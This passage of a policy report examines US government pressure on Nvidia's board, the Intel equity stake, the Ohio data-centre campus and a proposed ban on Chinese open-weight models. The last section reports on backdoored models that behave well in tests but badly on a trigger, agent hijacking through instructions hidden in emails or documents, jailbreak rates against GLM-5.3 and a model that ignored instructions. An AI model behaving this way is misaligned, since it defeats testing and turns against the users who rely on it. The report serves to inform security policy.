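Three days after Huang's return, the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage on Nvidia's board. The leaders it named were Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic.

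A Pentagon official denied this, telling Newsweek that the conversations "never happened" and that none of the three men had made such a proposal (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Both the Post's sources and this official were anonymous, so the public has little basis for choosing between their accounts. The Post reported only that officials discussed whether to use the threat, not that they delivered it to the directors.

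The law does not let a president appoint or remove a company's managers, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* pointed out in its summary of the report. The threat would have worked indirectly. One administration official told the Post that the government could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which would reduce its profits. To avoid that, directors might have accepted the government's choice of chief executive.

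Nvidia could have challenged such an order, but the law gives the president wide discretion. He may put military contracts first if he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. He must show that a material is scarce and essential only if he wants to control its general distribution in the civilian market. A court might still have asked why the need arose only when Huang left and disappeared when he came back. A private warning would have been harder to challenge, because a judge would have had nothing to review. Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the same law in February, which makes the Post's account more plausible but does not prove it.

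### The security case for keeping Huang

The administration argued that Nvidia is too important to the rivalry with China to lose its leader suddenly. According to a Financial Times report that Cook cited, several influential people in Silicon Valley had told Trump and Vance that Huang was essential to American progress in AI and to the wider economy. Reuters' sources described a narrower motive, saying that Trump and Vance had become convinced that Huang was the only person protecting open-weight models.

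The argument from continuity has some merit. Nvidia's chips run most of the models that the Pentagon uses, and the company is planning secure federal sites that will take years to build and equip. A long, disorderly search for a new chief executive might delay new chips or drive away senior engineers, and the Pentagon would have few other suppliers to use instead.

It is much harder to show that all this depended on one man. Kress ran the company for only 11 days, far too short a time to test her. The fall in the share price shows that investors were worried, not that chip deliveries would suffer. Nvidia could also have kept publishing Nemotron under another chief executive. If Reuters' sources are right, the claim about open-weight models is more about a policy the White House liked than about a threat to national defence.

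Senators also challenged Nvidia on security grounds. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, responded to the company's statement by asking "No national security risk? Based on what?" He also asked whether the FBI had given Huang a defensive briefing, in which officials warn people that foreign spies may be targeting them. John Curtis, another Republican, asked which officials had given their views and what they had told the board. Warren demanded the same information.

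Huang answered House members' questions for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he was the only witness at *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told him "I don't believe a single word that you say" and called for the committee to subpoena Nvidia's directors about Huang's departure and return. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, objected to Huang's view that American companies should be able to sell older chips to China when the government permits it.

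This is far more scrutiny than Congress gave the exclusion of Anthropic. The committees that Hegseth notified of that exclusion asked for no further information. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and several incoming chairmen have promised investigations. Congress can compel testimony and publish it, but it cannot undo the board's decision.

Nvidia has also strengthened its own oversight by forming a committee of independent directors to supervise export compliance and national security risks, and it is looking for a chief compliance officer. These steps would check Huang better if the board could still credibly threaten to dismiss him. Directors may hesitate to dismiss him again after the president helped reverse an earlier decision to let him go.

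### Power over the company and power over the state

In *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, Primack (2026) concluded that Trump had proved he could bully Nvidia's board and now had leverage over Huang. Trump had also mused about the government taking a stake in the company. The claim about the board goes beyond the evidence, because the directors might have brought Huang back anyway to rescue the share price. The claim about Huang is more convincing, because he owes his job at least partly to a president whose officials also decide where he can sell his chips.

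Nvidia's power comes mostly from how much the American economy and AI industry depend on it, not from defence contracts. Officials worried about losing Huang because of that dependence, which would exist even if the Pentagon bought nothing from the company. Few presidents would have spent a weekend on the personal troubles of a less important company's chief executive.

But it was Huang and his supporters who used this power, not the company as a whole. They persuaded the White House, which then put pressure on the directors, who are supposed to supervise Huang on the shareholders' behalf. The president and Huang both gained power, and the board lost some. This form of centralised control would not show up in a count of suppliers, because the number of chip companies did not change.

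Huang's access to the White House did not get Nvidia everything it wanted. On 16 November, while Trump was publicly saying he would welcome Huang's return, the administration issued the new export rule, which restricted Nvidia's sales in five more countries. The rule stayed in force afterwards. Officials would probably have delayed or softened it if Nvidia had simply captured the government.

Better evidence may come soon. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December, and the directors may also have to testify. The most useful records would be the board's minutes from 17 to 23 November and its messages with officials. If the directors had settled on Huang's return before anyone in government called, Trump was mostly claiming credit for a business decision. If they changed their minds only after officials mentioned licences, production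 orders or a government stake, Trump used powers that Congress granted for other purposes to choose the head of the country's most important chip company.

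## The government as shareholder and data-centre landlord: Intel and the Ohio campus

The US government is a large shareholder in Intel because, in August 2025, it turned grants it had already promised into stock. It held no stake in Nvidia when President Trump and Vice President Vance weighed in on who should run that company. In summer 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took part in deciding which AI company would get government-owned electricity at a very large data-centre campus planned for southern Ohio.

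### How grants became shares

Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, calls Intel the only company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced processors in the US. It lost $19 billion in 2024. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress had set aside about $52 billion to rebuild American chipmaking, partly because most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Intel became the largest beneficiary. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to give it up to $7.8 billion, in instalments that depended on progress at its factories.

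Intel was also due money from Secure Enclave, a programme to give the military a reliable domestic supply of advanced chips. The Pentagon manages it with the Commerce Department, and the money goes mainly into improving commercial factories (Albon (2024), *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). The detailed terms are secret. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder who is suing the directors and the Commerce Department, says in his complaint that he asked the company for the terms and got nothing (Paisner (2026), *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*).

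Intel announced the share deal on 22 August 2025. The government put in $8.9 billion, made up of $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion of Secure Enclave money, and received 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each. Intel called this a 9.9 per cent stake, a figure that compares the new shares with those that existed in June, so the government's stake in the enlarged company was closer to 9 per cent. The market price was nearly $25, which gave the government a paper gain of about $1.9 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

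The government also received a five-year warrant, which gives it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its foundry, the business that makes chips for Intel and other companies. If that happened, the government would gain the difference between the market price and $20 on each share, which comes to about $1.2 billion at a market price of $25 and about $7.2 billion at $50. Other shareholders would bear the cost, so selling the foundry becomes less attractive as Intel's share price rises.

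The government's Intel shares carry votes, although Lutnick had said before the deal that they would not (Fortune (2025)). The government must vote as the board recommends, with limited exceptions. One exception allows the Commerce Department to oppose any move that might unwind the deal, according to The Nightly's *Intel says Trump deal has risks for shareholders, international sales*. The government has no seat on the board and no special right to information.

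Three days after the announcement, Trump wrote that he had "PAID ZERO" for Intel. Paisner agrees, since the government handed over money it had already promised, but this is only partly right because the promise came with conditions. By the end of June 2025, Intel had earned but not yet received $850 million of the CHIPS money, and most of the remaining $4.8 billion or so depended on work it had not yet done. The deal released that money early and cancelled the conditions as far as the law allowed. Paisner's point is stronger for Secure Enclave, where Intel still has to meet its old obligations.

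### The board papers

The pressure on Intel began with a security complaint on 5 August 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton wrote to its chairman about chief executive Lip-Bu Tan's reported investments in hundreds of Chinese companies, eight of them with reported ties to China's military. Two days later Trump called Tan "highly CONFLICTED" and demanded his resignation. Tan went to the White House on 11 August. Trump later said that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and "ended up giving us $10 billion".

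According to papers from Paisner's lawsuit, which WIRED reported in November 2026, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro then told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). Primack adds that Shapiro advised the board to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration" and what officials could do for Intel, "including with customers".

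The board's minutes record that the terms, as they stood, were not attractive to the company. The directors approved the deal two days later.

Intel's lawyers deny that the board gave in to extortion. They argue that it negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Better terms could explain why the directors changed their minds. The full notes of their meetings would help to test that explanation, but they remain under seal at Intel's request. Paisner also objects that Intel's law firm, Skadden, had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work a few months earlier.

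Even so, this is much better evidence of official pressure than there is for Nvidia. Intel's staff wrote down Shapiro's words for directors who had to act on them, whereas accounts of the Nvidia talks come mostly from politicians and anonymous officials. The sequence also weakens the security explanation, because Trump dropped his demand for Tan's resignation even though a stake with no information rights did nothing to reduce any danger from Tan's Chinese investments.

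No court has decided whether the deal was legal. Paisner argues that neither the CHIPS Act nor any other law lets the government take shares in a listed company in this way, and he wants a court to cancel them. Intel warned investors at the time that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal void. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, the official who ran the Pentagon's industrial-base policy from 2023 to 2025 also doubts the administration's reading of the law. The Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026)), and a judge will hear it on 10 December. Even if the judge dismisses it, the threats may still have been real, because a board can lawfully accept poor terms to avoid something worse.

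### Taxpayers' gains, customers and the share price

Lutnick defended the deal as fair to taxpayers, saying "We should get an equity stake for our money" (Fortune, 2025). The administration saw the CHIPS grants as a giveaway, since public money would pay for factories and private shareholders would keep the profits. The argument is reasonable, and many people who dislike Trump would accept it for new subsidies.

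The argument for taking shares in return for grants is weaker when the government had already awarded the grants, because Intel had made plans based on them. The new deal also cancelled the government's rights to share in profits from the $2.2 billion it had already paid and to reclaim money in some circumstances. Intel had said in July 2025 that it was slowing construction in Ohio. If the purpose of the CHIPS Act was to get factories built in the United States, conditions on construction served it more directly than shares do. Shares can also lose money. The government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the 2008 financial crisis for about 60 per cent of the company, and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold its stake.

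Intel's shares have risen several times since officials began seeking the stake. They rose 5.5 per cent on the day newspapers reported the agreement, and about 25 per cent over most of that August. They rose again in June 2026, when Trump said that Apple had agreed to buy chips from Intel (Wheatley, 2026, *President Trump claims Apple has agreed to buy chips from Intel*).

The government's stake cannot be credited with all of this. Investors may have welcomed the cash and the end of the grant conditions regardless of who owned the shares. Apple has ordinary reasons to want a second manufacturer in the US, as well as reasons to please a president who sets tariffs. Analysts had predicted before the deal that companies might order from Intel to win favour, and Shapiro's remark about customers shows that at least one official had thought of helping Intel win orders. But nobody has published evidence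 that an official asked Apple, or any other customer, to buy from Intel. The best evidence of why Apple did so would be its comparison of Intel with its existing suppliers. If Intel won on price and quality, the government's stake probably mattered little.

### Talk of stakes in AI developers and Nvidia

Since the Intel deal, officials have talked about buying government shareholdings much more than they have bought them, at least among the leading AI companies. The clearest decision came in May 2026, when the Commerce Department agreed to exchange about $2 billion for shares in IBM, the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing. The government would reportedly receive about 1 per cent of GlobalFoundries.

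In June reporters learned that officials were considering government stakes in the leading AI developers. Trump confirmed his interest and spoke of a plan in which the American public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had discussed the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to households, but the size of the stakes was unclear and the details were still changing. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* reports that Trump's claim to be in talks with the big AI companies surprised some of them. The government does not seem to have taken any of these stakes.

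Discussion turned to a government stake in Nvidia after Jensen Huang's return. Trump had telephoned Huang twice during his absence (Mollman and Feldman). On 24 November, Trump told the New York Post that he had thought about a stake but had not raised it, and that it was "probably not too late". A week later, Semafor quoted senior officials as saying that people should take Trump's interest seriously. He had still not put the idea to Nvidia, according to Faisal's *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports* (2026). *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that nobody had announced a size, price or date. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned against a stake (Charles (2026), *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*).

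The Intel deal would be hard to copy at Nvidia. Nvidia was worth $4.3 trillion in August 2025, so a 9.9 per cent stake would have cost about $426 billion, or 48 times what the government put into Intel. The administration has no unpaid grants of that size to convert into shares, so it would need money from Congress or something else to offer Nvidia in exchange. Nvidia wants export licences more than almost anything else officials can offer. A negotiated stake would therefore be more troubling than the one in Intel, because the government would be selling decisions it is supposed to make on security grounds, much as it did when it demanded part of the revenue from chip sales to China.

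### The Ohio campus

The government's other large holding is in electricity, at a federal site outside Piketon in southern Ohio where it used to enrich uranium. Japan agreed to pay for a gas power project there as part of its 2025 trade deal with the US, in exchange for lower American tariffs. Officials say the energy investment is worth $33 billion (Steffen (2026), *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). The two governments will share the proceeds from selling the power until Japan has recovered its money, after which 90 per cent will go to the US.

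| Party | Part in the project |
|---|---|
| Japan | Pays for the power project |
| US government | Owns the former uranium site and the electricity |
| SB Energy, SoftBank's energy company | Runs the power plant for a fee, develops the campus and leases it out |
| OpenAI | Rents the data centres |
| Nvidia | Guarantees part of the financing and supplies the chips |

OpenAI's immediate landlord is therefore SB Energy, but the government controls the power the campus needs to operate. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick was helping to decide who would receive that power. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all approached him about the site.

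The campus would use about 10 gigawatts, enough for seven million homes, and could cost more than $500 billion. OpenAI had not made a profit and had no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders would have charged it high interest or refused to lend. In July 2026 Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of roughly $250 billion, covering both the construction debt and the rent. Nvidia and OpenAI were separately discussing finance for up to $350 billion of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had already invested $30 billion in OpenAI, so it would be guaranteeing the debts of a company it partly owned, which would then spend much of its money on Nvidia's products.

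Nvidia settled for a smaller deal in August. OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on the campus (Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), and Nvidia's restructured guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts (Lilly (2026), *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy and became the exclusive chip supplier (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*). Some reports put the first phase at 5 gigawatts and the whole campus at 10 rather than 8. The larger figures probably include power for cooling and other equipment as well as the computers.

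Much of this is still a plan. OpenAI has contracted for 8,024 megawatts, in phases from 2028 to 2032 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Route 23, Ohio*). The first phase was due to begin in 2028 with only about 800 megawatts. In November Pike County (2026) published proposed terms for up to 17 buildings. Each would be exempt from property tax for 15 years, and in return SB Energy would pay up to $1.5 billion to local schools and other public bodies. The county was still asking residents for comments and had no final agreement with the company.

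There are plausible commercial reasons for choosing OpenAI. It had been negotiating for weeks, wanted a great deal of power and could raise the money with Nvidia's backing. But Microsoft and Google could have borrowed cheaply without a guarantor, and nobody has published the criteria or the competing offers. Lutnick had also shut down Anthropic's newest models in June, weeks before the company approached him about the site. There is no evidence that the dispute counted against Anthropic, but a company in that position would still think carefully before challenging his next directive in court.

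### What ownership adds

As a customer, the Pentagon can decide what it buys and on what terms. As a regulator, the Commerce Department can forbid a sale, but it is supposed to treat similar companies alike. The government has no such duty as an owner. It can give a scarce resource to one company and refuse the others without explaining why, unless a law requires it to. This discretion is especially important in Ohio because the supply of electricity limits how fast any AI lab can grow. OpenAI's lease runs for 20 years, and a later administration would find it hard and expensive to give the electricity to another company.

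The government's Intel shares give officials less direct power than their size suggests, because officials cannot outvote the board and have promised to support it. The main exception is the warrant, which gives Intel a reason to keep its foundry, a decision that used to be the company's alone. The security argument for this is reasonable, since a foreign buyer or a break-up could leave the US without its own manufacturer of advanced chips. The voting terms mainly help the directors, because a large block of votes now backs whatever they recommend, which makes it harder for other shareholders to replace them.

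Informal influence probably matters more. Once the government owns part of a company, government officials look better when the share price rises, and Trump regularly boasts about Intel's. That gives them a reason to steer customers towards Intel or to be slow to punish it. The Commerce Department holds the shares and also decides which chips Nvidia and AMD may export. Even if it refused a licence for sound security reasons, the refusal could look like a favour to Intel, and the department would struggle to prove otherwise. The Pentagon has a smaller version of this problem because it relies on Intel for Secure Enclave. If the work goes badly, a public complaint would lower the value of the government's investment.

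The conflict does not always help Intel. In March 2026 the head of the US patent office ruled that partial ownership by a government can disqualify a company from challenging patents before the office's appeal board. The case concerned a Chinese company, but Intel's opponents may be able to use the ruling against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intel’s Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy* (2026). The patent office is part of the Commerce Department, so one part of the department may have harmed a company in which another part holds shares. This is evidence against the idea that every official now works for Intel's benefit. Tom's Hardware's *Intel warns shareholders* reported that Intel has also warned that foreign governments and customers may react badly to the stake. Some of them may well prefer a supplier that Washington does not partly own.

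Congress could remedy some of these conflicts fairly simply. It could move the shares to an agency that has no say over chip exports, set a timetable for selling them, and require an open competition for federal land and power. The government could still support Intel and build in Ohio, but these changes would take several decisions away from Lutnick, who licenses Nvidia's exports, oversees the Intel stake and helped to choose the tenant for what may become the largest data centre in the world.

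## The proposal to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal work

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, proposed keeping Chinese AI models out of federal systems and out of contractors' work for the government. They regard the models as a security risk, but the models are also some of the cheapest competition that American developers face.

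### How American companies use Chinese models

The chairmen's investigation began in April and focused on three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public found out only when an independent developer recognised the base model.

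Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending is a poor measure of how widely companies use the models. Other measures suggest that use is common. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model site over a year. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

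Neither figure measures how much the American economy depends on Chinese models. A developer may download a model, try it briefly and delete it, and OpenRouter counts only traffic through its own marketplace. Airbnb says its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. These would bar agencies and contractors from using Chinese models for federal work without a waiver, which officials would grant only in narrow circumstances. They would also bar operators of critical infrastructure from using the models for high-risk functions. Suppliers would provide an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The chairmen also want the government to let American open-weight developers use federal computing resources, and to direct agencies to use those developers'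 products.

The foreword to the report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models could be a worse problem, because people can copy them, rename them and build them into other products.

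Anysphere's case supports them on that point, since its customers could not easily have known where Composer 2 came from. But removing a model looks easier than removing network equipment, because nobody has to climb radio masts to do it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months during a war.

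### Risks on the user's own servers

When a company runs a downloaded model on its own servers or on an American cloud, the developer cannot see the company's data or monitor, alter or switch off the model. According to IANS, the committees accept that American hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

Other dangers lie in the model's parameters. A developer could train a model to behave well in tests but badly when a prompt contains a rare cue. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This might be an accidental result of training the models to avoid those topics, but a bank that installed the weaker code would be vulnerable either way.

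The government also warned in court that a future version of Claude might hide harmful behaviour. Tests cannot rule this out for any model, so a buyer's decision depends largely on how far it trusts the developer. Distrust of Chinese developers is easier to justify than distrust of Anthropic, because Beijing can compel Chinese companies to help its intelligence services. The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models. These are weaker evidence of danger to American users, because they show only that the Chinese army wants the models, much as the Pentagon wants ChatGPT.

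The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has looked for more ordinary defects. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported security weaknesses and censorship in DeepSeek's models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported mixed results for a newer model, which Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, had released in June. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, as a cautious contractor would.

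One set of CAISI's tests covered hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, calendar event or document. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to devise attacks for each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood them better than the other open-weight models but worse than the American closed ones. These results support testing each model separately, as the chairmen also recommend, rather than assuming that every Chinese model is equally insecure.

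GLM-5.2's safeguards were patchier. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. CAISI noted that users who host an open-weight model can get round its safeguards anyway. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* pointed out that these users also have to control access, keep logs and monitor use themselves.

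Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, raised more alarm. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had separately called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the security firm Irregular found the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. Irregular also found that it repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, which is a problem for any business that uses it.

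Weak safeguards, by contrast, mostly endanger people other than the company running the model. The chairmen cite attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule for federal contractors would not have prevented those attacks, because criminals could still download the model. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would create much the same danger. The misuse argument therefore applies to open-weight models in general, and is hard to reconcile with the chairmen's plan to support American ones.

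People also disagree about how urgent the danger is. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reported his warning, suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat and cited a British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

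That test predates GLM-5.3, so it is a poor guide to the newest models. It is also only mildly reassuring, because a gap of a few months closes quickly. UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the closed leaders on cyber tasks by four to seven months in June 2026, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025.

### What a contractor would save or lose

AI companies usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word, but a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many tokens to finish a job. Comparing the cost of the same work is more useful. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in its comparison. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that DeepSeek was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks. Its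 cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more.

| Kind of work | Cost with GPT-5.4 mini | Cost with DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Where DeepSeek did best | $1,000 | $470 |
| Where DeepSeek did worst | $1,000 | $1,410 |

A contractor that had to give up DeepSeek could therefore pay just over twice as much for some work and nearly 30 per cent less for other work. GPT-5.4 mini is one of OpenAI's smaller and cheaper models, so DeepSeek's price advantage over a leading closed model should be larger. A leading model can do harder work, but many companies don't need one to summarise a telephone call. Both developers have released newer models since the test, so the exact figures will have changed.

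The price advantage seems fairly recent, because CAISI's earlier evaluation found DeepSeek behind American models on cost as well as performance, and it may not last. The chairmen say that Chinese developers bear heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing, and that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms. They fear that companies will adopt the models while they are cheap and pay more later. That worry is reasonable for future versions, but a company can keep running the version it has already downloaded, and its main cost will still be the computing.

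Some of the low price may also come from copying. In September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run large distillation campaigns against American models. If so, American developers paid for research that their competitors now use to undercut them. This is a serious commercial complaint, but copying does not make a downloaded model more dangerous to the company that runs it. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, a draft bill that could lead to sanctions on the companies responsible.

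### Who would gain

Closed developers such as OpenAI and Google would gain if contractors replaced Chinese models with theirs. Anthropic would gain less, because contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work. But a company that chose Qwen so that it could adapt the model to its own data would be more likely to switch to an American open-weight model, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron or Thinking Machines' Inkling. Reflection, the start-up that the Pentagon admitted to its classified networks in May, wants to sell to the same customers.

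American open-weight developers would gain most from the chairmen's offer of computing time and government customers, because their models are not yet as good as Chinese ones. In the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the chairmen examined whether American policy leaves companies with a choice between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. If the ban took effect years before competitive American open-weight models arrived, closed developers would benefit in the meantime.

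Cloud companies have the least to lose from a ban. A contractor that moves from Qwen to Nemotron can keep paying the same American cloud company for computing. If it moves to a closed model, a large cloud company will often host that too. Nvidia is in a similar position because its chips can run any of these models.

The ban could hurt American companies as well as Chinese ones. By building on a Chinese model, Anysphere could offer its own without paying to train one from scratch, and other small developers can do the same. If the ban covered products built on Chinese models, these companies would have to rebuild their products or give up federal customers. The chairmen's worry about renamed models suggests that they would want the ban to cover such products. As with Claude, cautious contractors might also drop Chinese models from their commercial work.

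Supporters of open models mostly want better American ones. Simon Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argued that the government should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it would leave the field to China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed legal protection (a "safe harbor") for American developers who release their models' parameters. Neither idea requires a ban. In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* quoted Chinese industry experts who said that curbs would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The article is openly hostile to the inquiry, but CAISI's figures suggest that the experts are right about some kinds of work.

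Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, defended the chairmen's approach. He told Smalley that companies and utilities will always neglect security to cut costs, and that China uses state money to kill competition. His argument is strongest for products like Cursor, whose buyers may not know they contain a Chinese model, and for utilities, whose failures harm people who had no say in the purchase. It is weaker for a contractor that uses a tested model on a closed network to sort public documents. A bill of materials would show buyers which models a product contains at a lower cost than a ban, and would leave cheap models available for harmless work.

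China may itself restrict access to its most powerful models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicted that they would not remain freely downloadable, and Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access. American companies would then need another source of open-weight models whether or not Congress acted. A ban would also harm them less, because the Chinese models they had already downloaded would gradually become outdated.

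### What is law and what is proposed

The government-wide bar is still only a recommendation in a committee report, which has no legal force. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 already directs the Pentagon, with some exceptions, to keep certain Chinese AI, including DeepSeek's, off its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The chairmen's plan would therefore make the most difference to civilian agencies, their suppliers and infrastructure operators.

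| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pentagon limits on certain Chinese AI | Law since December 2025 |
| Zhipu on the Commerce Department's Entity List | In force; it restricts American exports to the company, not downloads of its models |
| No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI without special approval | Introduced in June 2025 |
| Sanctions for copying American models | Proposed in an April 2026 House bill |
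| Promotion of American open models and publicity about the risks of Chinese ones | In a bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 |
| Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in the administration |
| Bar on Chinese models in all federal work and high-risk infrastructure functions | Recommended by the two chairmen |

The administration has been more cautious than the chairmen. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials saw disclosure as a way to discourage companies from using the models while avoiding new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Under that plan, Airbnb, for example, would have to state on its website that it uses Qwen. It was unclear how much support the idea had.

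MeriTalk reported that Moolenaar introduced the No Adversarial AI Act with Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on his committee, so the idea has had support in both parties. But bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and Democrats will replace Garbarino and Moolenaar as chairmen.

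## What research and market figures show about defence buying and competition

A ban on Chinese models would push customers towards American developers by law. Ordinary military contracts could also change who leads a market, if winning one helped a company attract investors, staff and other customers. Economists seem to have published little on whether this happens in AI. The best evidence comes from weapons makers in the 1990s and from small research awards that the US Air Force made a few years ago, though neither is a very close match for AI.

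### From 51 prime contractors to five

In 2021 President Biden ordered the Pentagon to report on competition among its suppliers. According to the resulting report, *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which hold contracts directly with the Pentagon, fell from 51 to five during the 1990s. The five were Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon.

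| Type of weapon | Suppliers in 1990 | In 1998 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Such counts depend on how officials define the categories. The report lists only Boeing and Lockheed Martin as makers of expendable rockets in 2020, which leaves out SpaceX, whose main rocket is partly reusable.

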